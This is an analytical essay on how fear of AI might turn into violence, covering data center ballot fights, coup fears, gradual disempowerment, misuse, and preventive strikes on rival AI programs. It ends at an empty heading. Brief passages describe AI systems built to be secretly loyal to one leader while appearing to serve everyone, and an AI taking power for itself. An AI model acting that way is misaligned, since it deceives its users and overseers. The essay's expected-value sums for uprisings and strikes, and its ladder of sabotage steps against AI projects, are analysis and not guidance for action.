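On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters passed 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures favoring data centers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Only five of the 41 measures were complete bans. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, are due to vote in December.

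These victories may not stop projects that already have approval. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that state law often protects a developer's existing permits. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban on a lawful use of land, which is why local governments prefer moratoria, or temporary pauses. More than 300 cities, towns and counties had adopted a ban or a moratorium by October. Some local governments backed down, including a Texas county that dropped its proposal after a state senator threatened legal action.

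New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt on July 14 to state permits for new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, which was on its way to Hochul on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a statewide freeze in April. Oregon's governor has asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. A Virginia state senator proposed a three-year pause in October.

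Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced bills to stop all new data center construction until Congress passes laws on the dangers of AI. A narrower bill to make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades passed a House committee 52 to 0 in July. It would address complaints about electricity costs without stopping construction, so it might calm many opponents.

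### The 5G fires of 2020

A false belief about a local harm set off a wave of arson in Britain in the spring of 2020. People claimed online that 5G, the new generation of mobile phone networks, spread the coronavirus or weakened the body's defenses against it. Viruses can't travel on radio waves, and the disease was also spreading in countries without 5G. The phone companies' trade association had counted 77 arson attacks on masts by early May. Many of the masts had no 5G equipment, and one served a temporary hospital for Covid patients. Similar fires broke out in the Netherlands and elsewhere.

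Violence against people was much less common. Telecom engineers reported abuse, threats and some assaults, but no killings are known. One person acting alone can burn a mast, and someone who would never knowingly hurt anyone can think of it as damage to a machine.

In a survey by King's College London that May, 8% of respondents thought that 5G radiation was linked to Covid symptoms. That would be about four million British adults, or one fire for every 55,000 believers within a few weeks. If the roughly 200 million American adults who oppose a nearby data center had been equally prone to arson, there would have been more than 3,000 fires. The public record contains only a handful of attacks that might have this motive. (Prosecutors have charged an Arizona man over an explosion at a substation that serves data centers, but KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports no motive.)

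The comparison is partly unfair, because believers in the 5G theory thought the masts were killing people, while most opponents of data centers expect higher bills. The psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain and found that those who believed the theory tended to be angrier and, partly for that reason, more willing to justify violence. Opponents of 5G also had fewer lawful ways to object than opponents of data centers have, because Britain was in lockdown, with public meetings banned and that May's local elections postponed for a year. Nobody has shown, however, that the arsonists cared about elections.

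A similar rumor could spread about a data center, for example that it is causing cancer among children at a nearby school. This could be more dangerous than a true report about electricity prices, because people who believed it would see the data center as an urgent threat to children rather than an expensive nuisance.

### Small incidents, but no clear path to war

| Condition | A data center nearby | 5G masts in 2020 | A relative's injury blamed on a chatbot |
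|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Usually moderate | Mass death, for those who believed it | A death or serious illness |
| A near deadline | The vote, then the start of construction | Immediate | None, since the harm is done |
| A reachable culprit | The developer, local officials and the building | Masts and engineers | The company and its executives |
| Lawful routes that seem closed | Seldom, because opponents often win | Partly, during lockdown | Seldom, though lawsuits take years |
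| An act that seems to help | Weakly, since sabotage might delay construction | Strongly, because believers thought it removed the danger | Only as revenge |
| A group or moral code that permits it | Weak for harming people, stronger online for damaging property | Some online groups praised the fires | Very weak |

Fear of a local data center could produce frequent threats, vandalism and occasional arson, because there are many disputes and one angry person can carry out any of these acts. Attacks on officials are less likely but more dangerous. With 843 opposition groups across the country, a very small violent fringe could cause several incidents a year without the groups' approval.

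A sustained campaign of deadly attacks would be much harder to organize. Most groups want to stop one project and have little reason to continue once it is canceled. If the developer moves to another county, it angers a new group there. A campaign would need people who opposed data centers wherever they were built, probably because of some larger fear, such as job loss or human extinction.

War is even less likely, because governments don't fight one another over local problems such as low water pressure. Protests abroad have also mostly had domestic targets. In Spain's Aragon region, where American companies are building a large cluster of data centers, residents have mainly blamed their own elected officials, according to The Soufan Center. An army might attack a data center during a war, but for military reasons rather than local complaints such as noise.

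## Fear of seized power, gradual loss of influence and misuse

People who object to a data center usually want to stop one building, while others fear what AI will do to the balance of power in a whole society. Some expect a president or a company boss to use AI to seize control, and they blame that person. Some expect humanity to hand control to machines bit by bit, and they blame nobody in particular. Others worry that AI will give terrorists the means to kill millions, and they blame the terrorists. Because these groups differ on who is to blame, they want very different things done.

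### Power without people who can refuse

The soldiers and officials a ruler depends on sometimes carry out orders reluctantly. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon gave way within hours. The court that later removed him from office attributed this outcome partly to the soldiers' reluctance.

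Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with drones and software that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could make a system secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve every customer. Armies and ministries might then install it, and since AI helps to build later AI, the loyalty could pass to its successors. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them as thousands of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone else had only weaker ones.

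*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a further danger of automated armies. An attacker who hacked one could take control of it instead of just destroying it, as bombing would.

Some parts of seizing power may already be getting easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model the company considered too dangerous for public release, reduces the number of people a group needs to disrupt particular targets. A group that can disrupt a ministry is still far from able to govern a country. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government. It finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and weak oversight, don't depend on advanced AI and also occur in democracies. Someone who fears a takeover can therefore cite real systems as evidence, even if nobody is planning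 one.

Concentrated power is not yet a dictatorship, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from such concentration has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and that with few humans left to keep it in check, it could easily take power for itself.

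### The old case for resisting tyranny

The argument for resisting a tyrant is one of the few respectable arguments for political violence. John Locke made it in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke thought a traveler may kill a highwayman who threatens his life, because there is no time to go to court and no court can bring back the dead. The traveler may not kill a man who merely refuses to return his money, because a judge can get the money back. People who have no judge on earth may "appeal to Heaven", by which Locke meant taking up arms.

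An AI-backed dictatorship would fit this argument closely, because it might last forever and the dictator would control the courts. Many Americans already accept the principle. Kennedy's respondents who justified political violence were often thinking of resistance to tyranny. Someone organizing resistance to a coup would not need to invent a new moral code, as Paul Hill did to justify killing abortion doctors.

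This fear also gives people a reason to act before it is too late. Locke wrote that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because telling them to wait until they are in chains is no help. But he expected them to put up with a long series of abuses before they rebelled. Waiting that long makes sense only if rebellion will still be possible later, and it may not be once a ruler has loyal machines in place of an army and police force.

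A simple calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship would be 100 times as bad as a civil war, and that an uprising would have a 20% chance of preventing it. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover is really coming. The expected benefit of an uprising is then

*p* × 0.2 × 100 = 20*p*

and its cost is 1, the civil war. The uprising appears worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5%. If people could still resist after the takeover, they would do better to wait until they were nearly certain. A belief that the loss is permanent can therefore make very weak evidence look like enough.

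The numbers are invented, and the calculation, like the argument from extinction, leaves out that violence can bring the feared outcome closer. An uprising would give a government an excuse for emergency powers. If that raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, the expected harm of the uprising would double.

### How an army or a party could split

The worst outcome would probably come from a split among people who already have weapons, rather than from a popular revolt. England had such a split in 1642. Ireland had rebelled, and both Charles I and Parliament wanted an army to put the rebellion down, but neither trusted the other to command it. Parliament took control of the militia without the king's consent, the king called this illegal, and both began to raise troops.

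A president might plan to replace half the infantry with autonomous weapons under his direct command. The opposition couldn't tell whether he wanted to save money or to rule for life. Officers who would lose their posts would have a personal reason to believe the latter. If they resisted, the president would have a reason to deploy the weapons sooner, and each side would think it was only defending itself.

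His own party might also split. Governors, legislators and donors can bargain with a leader because he needs them. If AI will soon make them unnecessary, they have the most influence now, so those who doubt his intentions have a reason to break with him early.

An army that splits evenly is much more dangerous than one that mostly takes one side. In Spain in 1936, part of the army rose against the government and part stayed loyal. A coup that might have ended in days became a war that lasted almost three years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. A split army is the most plausible route from fear of AI to civil war, because the fighters would already have commanders, barracks and pay.

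Large-scale violence driven by fear of seized power would still require an unlikely series of events. Politicians regularly accuse their opponents of planning a dictatorship, and nearly everyone who hears this keeps voting. Most American adults suspect AI companies of trying to give themselves more power, but no known attack was clearly motivated by that suspicion.

There are also lawful ways to address these fears before resorting to violence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to test AI for secret loyalties and to share powerful systems among several institutions, so that no single group controls them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can leave room for the disobedience human soldiers are capable of, and suggests that countries might insist that even their enemies keep humans in command. But safeguards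 can also be abused. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* warned that a cynical leader could cite the danger of a coup to justify putting allies in charge of AI companies and acting against people he dislikes.

### Losing influence with nobody to blame

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without a tyrant taking it. They argue that governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need them. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, whose taxes fund the state and whose wages buy what companies sell. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, every government could become like an oil state.

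People could gradually lose influence without anyone wanting it to happen. A company that insists that humans make its decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone out of AI profits, people would have an income, but they would depend on the government much more than it depended on them.

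Kulveit and colleagues think that in the early stages people could become richer and enjoy less crime and better public services, while their votes and work mattered less each year. In the worst case, AI systems would eventually outbid people for land and energy, and humanity could die out.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind, which assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted. This is a large assumption, given how many data centers local voters have already stopped.

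But even someone who accepts this whole account would struggle to find a reason for violence in it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many actors and no single defining event. Suppose a city lets AI draft its budget, then lets it answer residents' letters, and after ten years no longer employs anyone who could do either job. The mayor who bought the first system saved money and left office long ago. Attacking the current mayor would not bring back the lost skills, and other cities would carry on as before. Many residents also used the system and liked it, so they would share some of the blame.

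The date is just as unclear. A resident who is angry about this one year could reasonably wait until the next, and the year after that. By the time the harm was obvious, revolt might be hopeless, because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early.

Ted Kaczynski is the strongest counterexample, because the dependence on machines that his manifesto warned of closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Since there was no culprit to attack, he targeted people who represented technology to him, the kind of substitution that Veilleux-Lepage expects. He could choose these substitutes alone, but a campaign needs many people to agree on the same ones.

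A sudden event can also turn a slow decline into unrest. In France in 2018, a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests, which drew on years of resentment in small towns. About eleven people died, most of them in traffic accidents around roadblocks. An automated decision to cut pensions might have a similar effect. But the protesters would probably demand their pensions, which a government could grant without restoring any human influence over AI.

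### Why fear of misuse leads to demands for policing

Hacking was the most widely shared fear in ABC's October poll, but there is no clear case on record of violence driven by fear of AI misuse. People who fear criminals usually want the police to deal with them. Nobody can identify the hacker or terrorist in advance, and the government already wants to catch him. Frightened citizens are therefore more likely to ask for checks on who buys dangerous biological materials, or limits on who can use the most capable AI, than to attack anybody.

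The violence to worry about would come from states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. AI that helped a novice design a pandemic could create this kind of vulnerability.

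A few people would use such a weapon even if it killed them. Bostrom doubts that reducing their number would help much. Devastating the world would take many attackers if each weapon killed a million people, but only one or two if each killed a billion. If nobody knows which kind will appear, the number of attackers needed might lie anywhere in a range of, say, five powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it removes about 6% of the risk.

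He therefore turns to policing. In one scheme he imagines, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also imagines governments locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, and thinks the public would support this after a few cities had been destroyed. At that threshold, the state could imprison about a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, or some 27,000 innocent people in the United States if one adult in a million were a plotter.

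By the same reasoning, a state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He notes that his hypothesis is compatible with one superpower imposing the controls on the rest of the world in a dire enough emergency. The United States made a narrower version of this argument before invading Iraq in 2003, when its leaders warned that Iraq might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. The invaders found no stockpiles, and the war killed well over 100,000 people.

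Bostrom doesn't recommend any of this. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says surveillance and world government could protect despots. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic conceded that Bostrom presents the need for safety as only one of several reasons, but still rejected his claim about surveillance. A government that had just lost a city might use the argument and ignore the caveats.

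### Objections to a vulnerable world

Critics question both the danger and the proposed remedy. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) also conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to threaten humanity's survival in the near to medium term. A lone person may want to end the world, but an attack on that scale would probably take a group, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group to want it. AI good enough to replace the other members of the group would weaken this objection, but it would also have to overcome practical obstacles in the laboratory, which advice alone may not remove.

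Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression helps create the people Bostrom fears. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and fight totalitarian ideas. A novel is weak evidence. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the number of such people would raise the risk by only about 6%. Repression could do much more damage by provoking ordinary rebellion.

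*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises a more serious objection, that the remedy would make a permanent dictatorship more likely. In Barnett and Scher's ratings, too, moving from light regulation to US control of AI worldwide lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk of authoritarian rule.

People who fear misuse and people who fear tyranny could therefore end up on opposite sides. During the Covid pandemic, some Americans saw restrictions meant to save lives as tyranny. In 2020 the FBI arrested a group of men over a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, whose restrictions had angered them. Juries convicted the two alleged ringleaders and acquitted several others. If a government responded to an AI-assisted attack with compulsory monitoring of every powerful computer, some people could see this as the takeover they had been expecting.

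### The six conditions

| | Seizure of power | Gradual loss of influence | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | A dictatorship nobody can remove | Possibly extinction, but hidden by prosperity | Up to millions of deaths or more |
| A near deadline | Strong: before loyal machines replace soldiers | None that anyone can name | The next attack, on an unknown date |
| A reachable culprit | A leader or the head of a company | Everyone who uses AI | An unknown attacker, or a state accused of sheltering him |
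| Lawful routes that seem closed | Strongly, if the leader controls courts and elections | Partly, as votes come to matter less | Rarely for citizens, but states may find diplomacy too slow |
| An act that seems to help | Removing the leader or refusing his orders | None | Arrests and surveillance, or force abroad |
| A group or moral code that permits it | The tradition of resisting tyranny | Very weak | Laws that already let police and armies use force |
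| Most likely violence | Civil conflict, improbable but very deadly | Isolated attacks on substitutes | Little by citizens, possibly a great deal by states |
| Strongest objection to this placing | A well-planned coup would be secret, so nobody would resist in time | A sudden shock could supply a culprit and a date | Terrorists may never do enough damage to frighten states into it |

The objection about secrecy is a good reason to doubt that people would rise up against a real AI-backed coup. It gives less reason to doubt that civil conflict could break out, because an army can split over a suspected coup that nobody was planning. The possibility that AI systems are secretly loyal to a leader could make this worse, because a leader would find it hard to prove that they aren't.

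How governments respond to the risk of misuse depends largely on whether a disaster comes first. Bostrom thinks that without unmistakable warning attacks, they may never be willing to take extreme measures. They have lived with thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without agreeing to get rid of them. After a single attack that killed tens of thousands of people, they might act much faster. The United States began a war in Afghanistan less than a month after September 11.

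## Why a state might strike a rival's AI program

The war in Afghanistan was a response to an attack that had already happened. A government that fears a rival's AI might start a war before the rival has done anything, because it expects to be much weaker in a few years. This would be a preventive war. (In a preemptive war, by contrast, a state strikes first because it thinks the other side is about to attack.)

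### The promise a rising state can't make

If two governments have a fair idea of how a war between them would end, they should be able to agree on roughly that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail.

One reason states go to war is that they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. In 1904, Russian leaders refused to make real concessions to Japan because they believed it wouldn't dare attack. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it struck at once, but the Japanese couldn't prove this without revealing their strategy.

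The other is a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger may promise, even sincerely, not to use its future strength against its neighbors. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to get more. Its neighbors know this, so they may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. This can happen even if no government is aggressive, dishonest or mistaken.

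Fearon adds that the weaker country may strike even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A state with much better AI might dictate trade terms, take disputed territory or decide who governs its neighbors without firing a missile.

Before World War I, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have enforced that promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk war in a crisis that had other causes. He suspects that preventive motives usually work this way.

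*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous of the two.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how strong the temptation to strike can be. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls all of it, and each values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain this year. Controlling all of it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The rival would have a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year, but a 0.9 chance from next year on because of its AI program. The winner keeps everything, and the other state, whose chances are declining, loses an amount *c* by fighting, whether or not it wins.

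If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning something worth 10, so war is worth

0.6 × 10 − *c* = 6 − *c*

If it waits, the most the rival can offer is to hand over everything for this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival only has to leave the declining state as much as it could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 10 − *c*, or 1 − *c*. If war would cost more than 1, the rival can leave it nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

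1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − *c*)

| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.45 | War |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 20 | −14 | 1 | Waiting |

The declining state strikes whenever *c* is below 5. It would accept losses from war equal to nearly five years' control of everything in dispute, even though the rival had just offered to give up all of it for a year.

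If the two states shared the disputed thing equally forever, each would get 5. When *c* is 3, war is worth 3 to the declining state and at most 4 to the rival, so both would do better by sharing. But the rival could break the agreement next year and take everything.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war, including preventive ones. Suppose the shift in the example were slower, with the rival's chance of winning rising by five percentage points a year and reaching 0.9 after ten years. The declining state would then strike only if *c* were below 0.5, a tenth of the earlier limit, because each year's concessions could make up for that year's loss of strength. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months, would therefore be more dangerous than steady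 growth to the same level.

The example treats a strike as a war that settles the dispute forever. But bombing a few data centers might set the rival back only a year or two, and the attacker would then face the same choice again, with an angrier opponent. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer.

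### How nuclear weapons and extinction change the sum

The cost *c* has to include the risk of retaliation. Suppose an ordinary war costs 1 and a nuclear exchange costs 100, which is ten times the value of permanently controlling whatever is in dispute. If *q* is the chance that a strike leads to a nuclear exchange, then *c* is 1 + 100*q*, which is below 5 only if *q* is under 4%. Few leaders could be confident that the risk was that low for a strike on the United States or China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

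AI could weaken this protection. Some analysts worry that it might help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces or shoot down its missiles. Fearon discusses this possibility in an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a groundless fear of losing the deterrent could still make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

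A belief that the rival's AI may kill everyone makes waiting less attractive. In the example, once war costs more than 1, waiting already means losing the whole dispute after the first year. Extinction changes the sum only if the state counts it as worse than that, which nearly any government would. Let *L* be how much worse it is, and let *d* be the amount by which a strike would lower the chance of extinction next year. The state then strikes if

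*c* < 5 + 0.9 × *d* × *L*

Suppose *L* is 1,000, ten times as bad as the nuclear exchange. If a strike would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, the state would accept any expected harm below 95, which on the figures above means up to a 94% chance of nuclear war. If the strike would lower the chance of extinction by only one point, the limit falls to 14, which means up to a 13% chance of nuclear war.

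A strike on a rival's AI program seems more likely to reduce the danger slightly than greatly, because projects in other countries would continue, probably including the attacker's own. A government that bombed its rival to save humanity would reduce the danger very little if it kept building the same technology itself.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the machine

A leader may fear that a rival state will control its AI, or that nobody will be able to control it. Either fear can lead to an airstrike, but the chances of reaching an agreement are very different in the two cases.

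If the AI will obey its owner, each side wants to be that owner. If nobody can control it, the winner of the race loses as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use made-up scores to compare the choices a state faces. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which many expect to come shortly before superintelligence.)

| What the state believes | Its own choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
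|---|---|---|---|
| Winning brings dominance at little risk | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Winning brings dominance at little risk | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Racing endangers the winner too | Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Racing endangers the winner too | Race | 3 | 1 |

In the top half, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. In the bottom half, a state does best by holding back if its rival does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores is meaningful. If the scores are taken literally, though, a state should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

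*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this second situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides want the same agreement but each needs to know that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could reassure a state whose survival is at stake, so inspections would be much more useful than declarations.

Negotiation can replace a strike only if both governments believe AI is uncontrollable. If one believes this and the other thinks AI is merely powerful, the frightened government has little to offer in a negotiation but just as much reason to strike. Warnings about extinction could therefore make war more likely if they persuaded only Washington or only Beijing.

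### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that threats could partly substitute for trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

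A state that rushes to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they may die along with everyone else if it doesn't. So the rivals will disable the project before it gets that far. Since every state can foresee this, none has much to gain by rushing. The argument doesn't depend on governments agreeing about which danger is real.

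Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of steps that a worried state could take:

1. Espionage against the rival's AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage that makes a new system turn out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centers or threats against things unrelated to AI.

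They think nuclear powers are already close to this situation, because sabotaging a huge project is easier than protecting it. For instance, burying data centers deep underground could make them take three to five times as long to build.

"Superintelligence Strategy" denies advocating attacks. It says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) describes what states will do anyway, and that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Several of its proposals would make a war less likely or less deadly. Governments would tell one another in advance what they would respond to and how, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. But the paper also recommends that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, so it partly advises them to prepare for sabotage, though not to begin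 it.

Fear of a rival's bomb led Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, to propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and it led the United States to seriously consider crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This is some evidence that a powerful state will often tolerate a rival's dangerous new technology, even when the rival can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

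### Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

An AI project has no milestone as obvious as a nuclear test. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that a state would have no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. The essay also argues that a threat to strike may not be credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

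Because decisive breakthroughs are rare, a state watching a rival's AI program may get mostly false alarms, even if its spies are good. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that the rival is about to achieve a breakthrough. Suppose also that the state's spies would notice a real one 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Each year would then bring a 1.8% chance of a real alarm and a 9.8% chance of a false one, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A government that struck at every alarm would usually be starting a war with a rival that was not about to achieve a breakthrough.

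Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They think a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if states can monitor and disrupt one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI system but weak enough for foreign governments to breach. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.

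Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that if AI became very good at repairing weaknesses in software, states might lose their milder options and have only missiles left to threaten with. If better methods let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centers, there would also be fewer obvious targets, so they expect MAIM to slow AI for a while but not to stop it. They also worry about a leader who has never accepted the theory behind MAIM. Deterrence works only if each side knows that the other would find its project intolerable, and a leader who sees AI as an ordinary industry would not expect an attack.

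The threat could be both too weak and too dangerous, though the critics seem to disagree about which it is. A rival that didn't believe the threat would ignore it, and the state that made it would then have to attack or back down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because a race without it could also end in war, and the delay it creates might give researchers and diplomats time to find something better.

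### Why leaders may hold back

The worked example assumes that the declining state knows what is coming, but governments may not. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since it is still only theoretical and nobody has dealt with it before. This would make a preventive war less likely, but it would be bad for safety, because such leaders would also ignore the risk of losing control of it.

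Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, likewise argue that the danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining the technology properly might help leaders manage it, or might convince them that they have to attack.

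Disbelief may not last, and Rendall and colleagues think a strike would become much more likely if one country could see that a rival's best systems were in an intelligence explosion. They also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over a threat to the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That is a weaker precedent than it looks, because photographs showed the missiles in Cuba and everyone knew what they could do. President Kennedy also had a limited demand, which the Soviet Union could meet by taking the missiles home, and a country can't remove its AI research in the same way.

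War could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. Fearon's article covers this kind of dispute, in which territory is itself a source of power, so giving some of it up makes the other side stronger and invites further demands. An AI race would make both governments less willing to compromise over Taiwan in a crisis that might have other causes. Fear of AI seems more likely to contribute to a war in this way than through a sudden attack on a rival's computers.

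AI also makes it harder to know who is ahead, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Each side might therefore overestimate its chances of winning, as happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904.

Government statements in 2026 give rivals some reason to worry. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, the *New York Times* reported in September. These boasts don't threaten an attack. But the problem Fearon describes is that a rising state can't easily promise restraint, and such statements make that promise even harder to believe. Several countries have also promised that humans will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, because a weaker state might want an automatic response in case an attack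 killed its leaders.

It is also far from clear that both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite research that traces the story of such a race mostly to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their agreement with that paper isn't independent support. If Rendall and colleagues are right, American leaders who act as though China is racing could create the threat they fear.

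Policies can also change the numbers in the example. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly commit not to "trample" other countries if AI gave it overwhelming power. This looks very difficult if those countries are sure that the United States will gain such power and abuse it. If they only suspect it, which the paper considers more realistic, partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend that the United States make itself more resilient, whoever gets ahead. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to fight to prevent it.

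Applied to governments, the six conditions come out differently for the two fears.

| Condition | A rival will dominate | Nobody can control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Loss of independence | Everyone's death, including the rival's |
| A near deadline | Before the rival's lead becomes decisive | Before anyone builds superintelligence |
| A reachable culprit | One government and its data centers | Every country's projects, including one's own |
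| Lawful routes that seem closed | Often, since promises of restraint are hard to believe | Less often, since both sides would gain from limits |
| An act that seems to help | A strike might restore the balance for a time | Only if it stopped the work everywhere |
| A group or moral code that permits it | Military doctrine and the duty to protect the nation | A treaty, or a claim to be protecting humanity |

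### Enforcing a ban by force

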